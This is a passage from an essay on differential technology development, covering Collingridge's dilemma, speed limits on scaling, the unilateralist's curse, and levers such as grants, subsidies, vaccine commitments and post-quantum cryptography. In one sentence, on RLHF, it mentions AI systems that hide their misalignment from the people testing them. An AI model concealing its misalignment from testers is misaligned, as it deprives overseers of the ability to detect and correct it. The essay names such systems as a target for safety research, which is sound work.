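So Sandbrink and colleagues seem to be right about technologies that do gradual harm and have a feasible substitute. This is a useful class that includes fossil fuels, but it probably doesn't include the engineered pathogens that their proposal is partly meant to address.

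Even here, the dilemma recurred with the substitutes. HCFCs and HFCs do much less damage to ozone, but like CFCs they are greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to cut HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which came into force in 2019. Researchers are still looking for better refrigerants, as in *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models* (2025). Manufacturers have therefore twice adopted safer refrigerants that turned out to have serious faults of their own. Both changes were arguably still worthwhile, because the refrigerants used before CFCs could poison people in their kitchens, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

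### Keeping decisions reversible

Collingridge thought that mistakes were unavoidable, so people should prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than try harder to predict. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". When nobody knows the control cost, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they turn out badly.

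Suppose that an electricity company expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new capacity. It can build one large station at a cost of 100, or twenty small ones at 6 each, for a total of 120. If the forecast is right, the large station saves 20. If the company finds out after building five small stations that it needs no more, it has spent 30 instead of 100. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of such a mistake is more than 20/90, or about 22%. How much it is worth paying to keep a decision reversible therefore depends on how likely the forecast is to be wrong.

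Genus and Stirling argue that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but neglect most of Collingridge's answer to it. Many of them respond with earlier consultation and more imaginative anticipation. Collingridge, as Genus and Stirling read him, would judge a technology less by its predicted consequences than by qualities observable now, such as flexibility and reversibility. He also wanted people to keep several technical options open, to go on examining technologies already embedded, and to rely less on experts whose work serves large organisations.

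Genus and Stirling also criticize Collingridge. He wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they would prevail against powerful interests. His preference for small steps also fits badly with problems such as climate change that seem to need large, rapid steps. Genus and Stirling suggest that small steps can add up to a radical change, but admit that the tension remains.

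Reversibility is attractive for DTD because it partly replaces foresight. Someone can prefer an easily corrected technology without knowing what will go wrong with it. Keeping options open is also a reason for cheap research on substitutes before anyone is sure they will be needed. When manufacturers stopped work on CFC substitutes in 1981, a small public programme might have kept the option open until 1987, but Dugoua knows of no government programme that paid for such research. The approach has a clear limit, however, because while a city can close a power station, nobody can recall a pathogen that has already spread or a published method for making one.

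### Speed limits

If a technology can't be reversed, another option is to scale it up slowly enough to learn along the way. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* is about how a regulator should do this when the company knows more than she does and cares less about the harm.

In their model a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody is sure which. A company chooses how far to scale it up in each period and can never scale it back down. People learn by doing, because wider use reveals effects, and by waiting, because some evidence takes time to appear. Learning by doing risks making a harmful technology permanent at a large scale, whereas waiting delays the benefits of a beneficial one.

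Here is a two-year example. A technology has a 75% chance of being safe. Each unit of scale is worth 2 a year to society if it is safe and costs society 4 a year if it is harmful. The company can operate at a scale of 0, 2 or 10. A test for the harm will be ready at the start of the second year, but it works only on a product that people are using. Ignoring discounting, society's results are:

| Plan | If safe | If harmful | Expected value |
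|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale from year 1 | 40 | −80 | 10 |
| Small scale in year 1, then test and decide | 24 | −16 | 14 |
| Nothing in year 1, then a small start, test and decide | 20 | −8 | 13 |

The second plan is best for society. But suppose the company receives all of the benefit and bears only a quarter of the harm. Going to full scale immediately is then worth 25 to the company, and the second plan only 17, so without regulation it will scale up at once.

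An adaptive speed limit prevents this. The regulator works out the path she would choose if she ran the technology herself, and sets that path as the cap. In this example, the cap is 2 in the first year. In the second year it rises to 10 if the test finds no harm, and otherwise stays at 2. The company may go more slowly than the cap, and pays nothing as long as it doesn't exceed it.

The first theorem is that no other rule guarantees society a better result, whatever the company privately knows and however little of the harm it bears. In the example, the guarantee is 14. If the company knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than the path she would have chosen herself. If it knows more, the result can only improve. Suppose the company has discovered by itself whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the company will lose money at any scale, so it stays at 0 and society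 loses nothing. The expected value to society rises to 0.75 × 24 = 18.

A tax is less dependable than the cap, because the rate needed varies between companies. In the example, a first-year tax of 1.2 on each unit above the small scale would deter the company from going straight to full scale, which would then be worth 15.4 to it, compared with 17 for starting small. But a company that bore none of the harm would still go straight to full scale (20.4 compared with 18), whereas the cap would prevent both companies from doing so.

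The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep her word. Other rules can give the same guarantee, for instance by also paying the company to scale up as far as the cap. But once the company has started, the regulator would do better to stop paying, because a company with bad news would then hold back sooner. When there is a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the full guarantee and that she never has a reason to abandon. It requires what she would want at each stage, so she does not need to bind herself in advance.

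These results are strong, but they depend on the model's assumptions that the company is always at least as willing to gamble as society and never profits from a harmful technology. The makers of CFCs arguably did profit from one. If the company in the example made money either way, it would always scale up to the cap, and society would get 14 but never the 18. A company that was more cautious than society, perhaps because it feared lawsuits, could hold back a good technology, and a cap would not speed it up.

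A speed limit does not fully escape Collingridge's dilemma, because the regulator also has to know how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. She can set one without knowing what the company knows, but she still has to suspect a danger. A regulator in 1928 would have had no reason to cap CFCs. By 1974 there was a reason, and limiting new uses then could have kept industries from becoming more dependent on them while scientists studied the atmosphere.

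Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them. Such learning by doing is a fair reason to raise a cap, but it is weaker evidence about harms that would appear only at a larger scale than anyone has tried.

The model assumes perfect enforcement. The regulator can always see how far the company has scaled up, and the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite, so the company never exceeds it. The model also has only one company, so no rival in another country can carry on while that company waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

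Even the Montreal Protocol had trouble with enforcement. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% after 2012, although countries had reported almost no new production since 2006. The EIA, an environmental campaign group that investigated the source, says that a rise this large could have delayed the recovery of the ozone layer by a decade (EIA 2021). Emissions later fell, and scientists attributed 60% of the decline to China. The rise went on for several years before anyone reported it, even though CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and scientists in any country can measure it there.

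## Whether the order of inventions can be changed

The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can set a technology's pace because only one company is able to build it. Most technologies have many possible inventors, and people often infer that nobody can choose when an invention arrives. If they are right, foresight is no help and DTD is impracticable. But this view runs together three claims:

1. Completion: people will eventually build everything feasible.
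2. Ripeness: each invention arrives about when its prerequisites do.
3. Fixed dates: nobody can change when an invention arrives.

DTD is compatible with completion, since "eventually" leaves the order open. It is mostly compatible with ripeness too. If the prerequisites for two technologies arrive in the same decade, either technology could come first, and a funder could work on a prerequisite that only the protective one needs. Only the claim about fixed dates would rule DTD out, and it would have to be true of both technologies, because speeding up the protection can change the protective lead even if nobody can delay the danger.

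### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, conjectured that unless research effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines. A computer needs some kind of switch, for example, but relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all serve as one. The conjecture is therefore compatible with Sandberg's point that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build.

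Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour determines where the piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. He allows that the choice of which research to fund might bring some capabilities sooner, and he thinks the eventual results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive.

The conjecture could be false because some possible technology is too difficult to develop however long people try, or because people never develop one that they could have. Either would be hard to detect, since the conjecture sets no deadline. Babbage's calculator went unbuilt for about 170 years and still counts as evidence for the conjecture, but a delay that long would be enough for almost any protective purpose.

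Sandberg finds the conjecture worrying because some possible technologies may be able to end the world. He considers this a good reason for coordinated efforts to stop the conjecture from coming true, which is a far more ambitious aim than changing the order of inventions.

### Simultaneous discovery and neglected inventions

The best evidence for ripeness is that people often make the same invention independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries appear to have been made by only one person because other researchers stopped when they learned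 that someone had beaten them.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a more dangerous example. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction might cause an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, but he assumed scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. He was right, so his silence alone could not have kept the idea secret for long.

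In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said he thinks breakthroughs have a window of time in which they can take effect. For example, researchers had important ideas about how to train neural networks long before those ideas had much effect, because computing was too expensive. If the ideas had still been missing when computing became cheap, any PhD student could have experimented, and someone would probably have found them. A breakthrough of this kind cannot have its effect much before the window opens, and it is unlikely to come much later.

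A list of simultaneous discoveries can't show that this is true of inventions in general, because it leaves out inventions that were feasible but that nobody made. The semaphore telegraph, for example, was feasible long before it came into use. It relays messages along a chain of towers with movable arms, whose positions an observer at the next tower reads through a telescope. Telescopes existed by 1608, and Robert Hooke described such a system to the Royal Society in 1684, but the first long line, Claude Chappe's from Paris to Lille, did not open until 1794. Sandberg calls such inventions "sleeping beauties" and says they are not uncommon. He also thinks the order of many technologies is highly contingent because they develop slowly and independently of one another.

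The essay *No True Scotland* collects surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies, and argues that technology has more viable paths than we would naively assume. It also considers the objection that such cases may reveal little about modern technology. This objection seems serious, because news of an invention now reaches most of the world within days, and one society's neglect of an idea rarely keeps it from the others.

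The telephone and the semaphore suggest different answers about whether the timing of inventions can be changed, partly because they required different resources. One person with a workshop could experiment with telephones, but a semaphore line needed a chain of towers and a paid staff before it could carry a useful message. It therefore had to wait for a government that wanted one badly, as revolutionary France did when it was at war. Protective technologies are often like the semaphore in that they are feasible, but hardly anyone will pay for them until the danger is close. Technical feasibility may therefore be a poor guide to when they will arrive, which gives funders more room to change the date.

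### When competition forces the pace

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Most historians and sociologists who study inventions in detail reject it because they see people arguing and making choices, while scholars who study whole centuries see trends that nobody seems to control. Dafoe, who worked on this dispute as an academic, thinks both groups are describing something real, and he proposes a mechanism that connects what they observe.

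In the short run, individual societies can choose which technologies to adopt, but military and economic competition limits which of those choices can last. If a society ignores a new technology and a rival becomes richer or stronger by adopting it, the society must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to the rival.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shogunate gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This lasted for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, suggested that Japan had so much freedom only because it was an island and hard to invade.

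Dafoe uses the case to show that a society cannot opt out forever, but it also shows how long one can hold out when its rivals are far away. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition makes the leaders of modern states more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion. They study adoption, mostly of technology invented abroad, so their argument bears more on how fast a technology spreads than on when someone first makes it work.

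Competition favours technologies that give their owners an advantage, and these can include protective ones. A protective technology that also saves money will spread with little help. One that puts its owner at a disadvantage is harder to sustain, though it may last for a while. Dafoe cites an example from the historian Thomas Hughes: Britain kept its small local power stations, which arguably suited its politics, until they became too expensive compared with a national grid. So people probably have most control over timing when they give up little by holding back or when their rivals are weak, and least when a dangerous technology would decide a war.

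Dafoe thinks differential technology development is a very important idea but sees good reasons to doubt that it is feasible. It requires finding two viable paths and predicting where each will lead. Knowing the next viable step in a technology is worth a lot of money, so companies are already looking for it. This is a strong argument against expecting to find neglected technologies that would be profitable, but it applies much less to protective technologies that nobody can sell.

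### Which orders are open

The order in which two technologies are invented can be changed unless one needs the other. No policy could have produced telescopes before clear glass, or electric telegraphs before people could use electricity.

Dafoe's example of an open order is the seat belt. A seat belt does not require a combustion engine, so engineers could have developed it before there were cars, although few people would have wanted one. A lack of demand is easier to overcome than a missing technical prerequisite, because a government can pay for something before many people want it.

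If a protection can't be developed until the danger exists, people may still be able to shorten the gap between the two. For example, nobody can test a vaccine against a particular engineered virus before knowing what the virus is, but people can build the factories and develop the general methods beforehand.

Sometimes a dangerous technology and the defence against it both depend on a third technology. Developing cheap DNA synthesis sooner, for instance, would bring forward both a weapon and a defence that need it, so the defence's lead over the weapon would stay the same. To lengthen that lead, a funder would have to work on the obstacles that only the defence still faces.

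### How far one team can move a date

Suppose three teams are working on a technology and would finish in years 10, 11 and 15. Stopping the leading team delays the technology from year 10 to year 11, however much that team had spent or achieved. Stopping only the second team doesn't change the date, while stopping both delays it by five years. In general, stopping the leading team delays the technology by that team's lead over the next, as long as the others carry on as before.

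Simultaneous discovery matters for differential technology development (DTD) because stopping one inventor may barely delay an invention that others are also close to making. If Bell had given up on the morning of 14 February 1876, Gray would probably have produced the telephone only slightly later.

How long stopping one team delays an invention depends on how many teams are working on it, even when nobody knows which is ahead. If each team working alone would take 20 years on average, and its chance of success stays constant over time, the average wait for the first success among n independent teams is 20/n years. Stopping one of ten teams then lengthens the average wait from 2 years to about 2.2, while stopping one of two lengthens it from 10 years to 20.

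In practice, stopping the leader also changes how fast the other teams work. The shift is larger if they were learning from the leader's publications, because they slow down too, and smaller if the leader's engineers go to work for the runner-up.

Some leads are also very long. ASML, a Dutch company, has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. Several people in the industry told Nielsen that its advantage is enormous and surprisingly hard to replicate. He does not doubt that others can do it, but thinks they might need well over a decade. The decisions of a firm that far ahead can affect how soon everyone else gets the technology.

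The same reasoning limits how much credit people deserve for speeding up a protective technology. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF, but AI companies needed some such method to make their chatbots useful. Dafoe suggests, only as an illustration, that without any investment in safety the method might have arrived about two years later, once the market demanded it. In that case, the safety researchers' contribution was to bring RLHF forward by two years, which may still be worthwhile if a danger would soon follow. He recommends looking for safety work that the market would not do in time, such as work on AI systems that hide their misalignment from the people testing them.

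### The unilateralist's curse

When many actors can each release a technology, one mistaken decision may be enough to release it. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Each country decides separately, and all of them may want what is best for the world. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefits, but one disagrees and releases the particles.

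Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. Let the project be harmful, and let each of n actors have a probability q of wrongly judging it beneficial. One actor holds back with probability 1 − q. If their errors are independent, they all hold back with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 10%, this gives:

| Number of actors | Chance that someone goes ahead |
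|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Each actor in the table is right nine times out of ten, so none is reckless. Sandberg sees the curse as further support for the completion conjecture, because with enough actors somebody is likely to develop almost any technology, even if doing so is a mistake.

A real example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

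Bostrom and colleagues also model where q comes from. Each actor's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each actor has about a 16% chance of thinking it positive, and the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead is about 58%. If the true value is −2, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to 11%. So the curse is worst for projects that are only moderately harmful. This is somewhat reassuring about obvious catastrophes, but people may also make bigger errors about technologies with very large effects.

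### One willing funder

Sandberg points out that the same mathematics can favour DTD. A worthwhile protective project may need only one funder to recognise its value. Even if each of ten funders has a 70% chance of wrongly turning it down, the chance that all ten do so is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Preventing a dangerous technology, by contrast, requires every capable actor to hold back.

This advantage depends on whether one funder can pay for the whole project and whether the project is really protective. Having many independent funders also makes it more likely that one will back a harmful project it has mistaken for a defence.

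Even when one actor can start a protective project, putting the protection into use may require others to cooperate. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one actor can block a good initiative, as when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it. If each of ten countries independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block the treaty. A single laboratory can develop a vaccine, but screening DNA orders works much less well if one supplier declines to screen, because an attacker can order from that supplier.

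### When decisions are not independent

Both calculations assume that people make errors independently, but often they don't. Ten actors who all rely on the same report will tend to be right or wrong together. If their judgements always coincided, the chance that someone releases the harmful technology would be 10% rather than 65%, but the chance that all ten funders reject the worthwhile defence would rise from 3% to 70%. Agreement among experts can therefore reduce rash action but also leave good projects unfunded, which is one reason Sandberg values a variety of evaluators.

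Actors may also respond to what they expect others to do, so fear of a rival can make all of them more likely to go ahead. When war broke out, Rotblat told colleagues about his discovery because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

Careful reasoning about other people can have the opposite effect. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers scientists deciding whether to write a paper that may be dangerous. The paper is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. A scientist's decision matters only if nobody else writes the paper. If there are three scientists and the other two would write it whenever they thought it good, her decision matters only when both thought it bad. Even if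 her own impression is favourable, the chance that the paper is good is then only 25%, so she should not write it.

But if everyone reasons this way, the scientists can no longer infer from silence what the others think. The post's solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to write the paper only some of the time. With 15 scientists who consider the two kinds of mistake equally bad, the right frequency is about 15%. By the post's formulas, a bad paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all of them simply follow their impressions, but a good paper fails to appear about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time, whether the paper is good or bad, but only if the scientists can consult one another and their errors are independent.

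Bostrom and colleagues know that rational actors can reduce the curse in this way, but they question whether such sophisticated reasoning is practical. They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone, for example by sharing information or deferring to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not clearly support the principle, which its proposers concede. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises the possibility that people already conform about as much as they should, without thinking about it.

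There is a little evidence on how people behave in similar situations. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites research on federal auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize's value. The bidding firms allowed for this very well. But a firm that bids often can learn from its losses, whereas a scientist may have to decide only once whether to publish something dangerous.

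## Speeding up protective technologies

A funder who has found a worthwhile protective technology still has to bring it into use sooner than it would have come anyway. Researchers have to make it work, firms have to produce enough of it, the price has to fall, and people have to switch. Each of these stages takes time, and the main levers act on different ones:

| Lever | Delay it shortens |
|---|---|
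| Research grants | Getting to a working version |
| Purchase commitments | Final development and building factories, which firms put off when they are unsure of finding buyers |
| Subsidised deployment | Waiting for the price to fall |
| Standards | Waiting to see which version everyone else will use |
| Crash programmes | Doing one after another things that people could do at the same time |

Suppose a defence needs four years of research, two years of factory building and six years for people to adopt it. Halving the research time would bring the defence forward by two years, and halving the adoption time would bring it forward by three. A research grant can do little to speed up adoption. Nelles, Salihu and colleagues write in *Lessons from the History of Technology Diffusion and Adoption* that a firm's decision to adopt a technology rarely depends on a single factor. The factors include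 cost, skills, the workforce's attitude and whether related technologies are ready. Solar power, for example, depends on batteries.

### Research grants and scarce researchers

Some of the best evidence on grants comes from competitions in which officials ranked the applicants, because firms just above and just below the cut-off are otherwise similar. Sabrina Howell used such rankings from the US Department of Energy in *Financing Innovation* (2017) and found that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a small firm's chance of later attracting venture capital and increased its patents and revenue. She thinks the grants worked because they paid for prototypes. In medicine, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues estimated in 2019 that an extra $10 million from the US National Institutes of Health leads to between two and three more patents by private firms.

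These are good reasons to think that grants produce more research, but neither study measured how many years earlier anything arrived.

Money also buys less research than it appears to. Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of qualified people changes slowly. When the US government spent more, a significant part of the increase went into higher pay for the same people. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If the time saved is proportional to the research done, a programme that officials expect to save 3 years would save between 2 and 2.3 years.

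Goolsbee also pointed out that higher wages make research more expensive for firms that get no government money, so public spending crowds out some private research. For most purposes this is a pure loss, but for DTD the effect depends on what the researchers would have been doing instead. A programme that hires them away from a dangerous technology slows that technology as well as speeding up the defence, but it may achieve nothing if it hires them away from another defence. The shortage of researchers should ease over a decade or so as good pay attracts students, so it matters most when a funder needs results quickly.

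Researchers are also reluctant to change subject. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. He found that it takes a lot of funding to get a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic. Sandberg, by contrast, thinks academic research follows funding readily, "perhaps too readily". Both could be right if scientists are quick to describe their existing work in a funder's terms but slow to do different work. The targeted grants Myers studied also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

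Sandberg suggests looking for technologies that few people have studied. Early work in a new area often yields large gains, whereas later work must be increasingly extensive to find anything new. He considers a subject's lack of glamour a good sign.

### Solar power and the learning curve

Solar power is the best-known case of governments speeding up a substitute technology. Sandberg notes that the first supporters may have worried mainly about fossil fuels running out, with pollution and climate change becoming strong motives later. For many years solar electricity was too expensive to compete. But solar modules have followed Wright's law, with the price falling by about 20% for each doubling of the total number ever shipped (Swanson's law). After n doublings,

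price = starting price × 0.8ⁿ

After ten doublings, cumulative output is 1,024 times its starting level and the price is about 11% of the original. This takes 20 years if cumulative output doubles every two years, and 30 years if it doubles every three. A subsidy that shortened the doubling time from three years to two would therefore bring the low price forward by ten years.

Such a subsidy is most effective early on. Suppose that firms have made 100 units and that the total doubles every two years. An extra order of 100 units doubles the total at once and brings price cuts forward by about two years, if later sales grow in proportion. Ten years later the total is 3,200, and the same order brings price cuts forward by about a month.

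All this assumes that making more modules makes them cheaper. The causation could run the other way, since people buy more when prices fall. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer tried to separate the two effects in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). They studied American military production in the Second World War, when the government placed orders to meet the needs of the war, not in response to falling prices. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to accumulated experience and half to a trend that would have continued regardless of how much was produced.

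If the fall in solar prices divides in the same way, half of it comes from experience and half from other causes, and the subsidy gains less than ten years. Without the subsidy, output doubles every three years, so the half due to experience slows by a third while the other half continues at the same rate. The price then reaches 11% of its starting level after 24 years, four years later than with the subsidy. Four years is still a lot, but a planner who assumed that experience caused the whole price fall would have overestimated the gain by six years.

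Studies of solar power also find that deployment helped lower costs, though mostly not because workers got better with practice. In *Beyond the Learning Curve* (2006), Gregory Nemet traced most of the fall in cost to larger factories, more efficient modules and cheaper silicon, and found that experience only weakly explained these changes. In *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018), Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik studied the decline from 1980 to 2012. They found that public and private research was the most important cause over the whole period, but that economies of scale were nearly as important after 2001. They credit about 60% of the decline to policies that enlarged the market, because a larger market gave firms a reason to build big factories and pay for their own research.

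Todd Gerarden reached a compatible result with a model of competition between manufacturers. In *Demanding Innovation* (2023), he estimated that subsidies to buyers raised global adoption of solar panels by 49% between 2010 and 2015, leaving aside any innovation the subsidies caused. Including that innovation raised the estimated benefits to society by at least 22%. He also found that a subsidy in one country increases adoption in others, since manufacturers sell the improved panels everywhere. One government can therefore speed up adoption worldwide, but it has little financial reason to, because much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for the subsidy.

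The case for subsidised deployment seems fairly strong for mass-produced goods. It doesn't apply to every technology, since the cost of nuclear electricity rose even as utilities built more reactors.

### Paying for vaccines in advance

A vaccine company may hesitate to build a factory, or even to finish developing a vaccine, if it is unsure that anyone will buy it. Governments can remove this doubt with policies that raise demand. Amy Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), examined American policies that did this for vaccines against particular diseases. Clinical trials of new vaccines for those diseases rose about 2.5-fold. She found no similar increase in earlier-stage research, so the prospect of sales seems to have moved existing candidates into trials without producing new ideas.

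This helps explain the dispute over the pneumococcal advance market commitment. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children. Companies that agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose were paid a subsidy on early doses that brought the price to $7.

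Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder assessed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). By then, immunising more than 150 million children had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

Critics, including the sociologist Donald Light, objected that much of the money would go to companies for vaccines they had already developed. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and two improved versions were nearly ready when the scheme began, so the commitment probably did little to speed up the invention of the first vaccines. But children in poor countries needed factories and a supply contract more than another invention, and the commitment provided for both. The five-year figure is weaker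 evidence than it looks, because it rests on a single comparison, with rotavirus, and the two vaccines differed in other ways.

Operation Warp Speed, which the United States launched in May 2020 against COVID-19, combined purchase commitments with a crash programme. That August, its leaders, Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, outlined plans to deliver tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and up to 300 million by mid-2021. They planned to get from the first human trials to the large efficacy trials in under six months, compared with 12 months for the Ebola vaccine. The programme backed six candidate vaccines of three types and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which worked.

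If vaccine trials take eight months and building a factory takes six, building during the trials instead of afterwards cuts the total from 14 months to eight, but some factories will be useless because their vaccines fail. If a factory costs 100 and each of six candidates independently has a 30% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one will work. Building all six factories at once costs 600, compared with an average of 88 if the government waits and builds only one for a successful candidate. Building early is therefore worthwhile if having a vaccine six months sooner is worth more than about 580. In a pandemic it is worth far more. Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the first 3 billion courses of annual capacity had a global benefit of over $5,800 per course.

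Regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists in China published the virus's genome. Manufacturing was slower. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the two companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, less than a third of the 200 million due by the end of March.

It is hard to tell how much sooner the vaccines arrived because of Warp Speed. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, though it had a $1.95 billion order that depended on the vaccine's success. Moderna relied much more on public funding. Both companies also drew on years of earlier research into messenger RNA and the spike proteins of related coronaviruses, which is partly why a crash programme could finish the job in a year.

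### Why the Manhattan and Apollo projects are poor models

People who want a protective technology quickly often call for a new Manhattan Project or Apollo programme. Sandberg thinks each of the originals probably brought its goal forward by at least a decade, but he calls them bad examples because both were part of a security race and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Few protective technologies will get as much funding as these two projects, each of which took about 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year, according to a 2009 calculation by Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service.

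The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also had unusual goals. In a 2010 paper on climate policy, David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin argued that the government was the only customer for both projects, so nobody had to make the result cheap or persuade anyone else to use it. Apollo, for example, met its goal by landing two people on the Moon. Most protective technologies work only if thousands of organisations install them, which a central team of engineers can't do for them.

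### Encryption that resists quantum computers

The move to quantum-resistant encryption shows how long the later stages can take even when people understand the danger well. Secure communication over the internet relies on public-key cryptography. It lets two computers agree on a secret key for encrypting what they send, and it lets them sign things digitally, so that a user knows a website or software update is genuine. The common methods are secure because they rely on mathematical problems that are very hard for ordinary computers to solve. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring huge numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a related problem called the discrete logarithm.

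In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for replacement methods 22 years later, in 2016, as Caballar (2026) recounts in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*, and published its first three standards in August 2024. The US government's general target for completing the switch is 2035, 41 years after Shor's discovery.

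Part of the delay was useful, because nobody can prove that the new methods are secure and it can take years of attempted attacks to expose the weak ones. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) lists several failures. In 2022 researchers used ordinary computers to break a candidate called SIKE. In July 2026 the designers of HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two rounds of NIST's evaluation, withdrew it after someone published an attack. If NIST had rushed out a standard based on SIKE, organisations that relied on it alone would have been less safe than before they switched.

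A hybrid key exchange makes users less dependent on the new quantum-resistant methods being sound. Two computers combine one of these methods with a conventional one, so an attacker has to break both. If the new method fails, users have lost some computing power but are no worse protected than before. This makes it reasonable to adopt the protection before anyone is fully confident in it.

### Mosca's inequality

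An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists ("harvest now, decrypt later"). The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this into a simple test. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years until an organisation has finished switching, and z the number of years until an attacker has a suitable quantum computer. Data are exposed if

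x + y > z

With x = 10, y = 8 and z = 12, x + y exceeds z by six years. The attacker can read messages from year 12. A message sent today is safe because it needs to stay secret only until year 10, but one sent in year 8, just before the switch, has to stay secret until year 18. In total, the attacker could read six years of traffic too soon, namely the messages sent between year 2 and year 8.

Messages that an attacker can store need protection if they are sent after z − x, which is year 2 in this example. The switch comes in year 8, so the real lead is minus six years. The data are exposed even though the switch comes four years before the quantum computer arrives in year 12, which makes the protective lead, D − P, positive.

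To forge a signature, an attacker needs a working quantum computer at the time, so recording traffic in advance doesn't help. For most signatures x is effectively zero, so an organisation that switches in year 8 has four years to spare.

### How far off the danger is

Nobody knows z, but estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA encryption have fallen quickly. Size is measured in physical qubits, the basic hardware components. These make frequent errors, so a machine needs many of them to produce one reliable "logical" qubit. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that breaking RSA with a 2,048-bit key would take about 20 million physical qubits. By 2025 Gidney had lowered the estimate to under a million.

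Several lower estimates appeared in 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) covers the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin and also discusses Pinnacle, a proposed design for attacking RSA. Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reports an estimate by the firm Oratomic for machines that use individual atoms as qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a type of superconducting qubit that the company Alice & Bob is developing.

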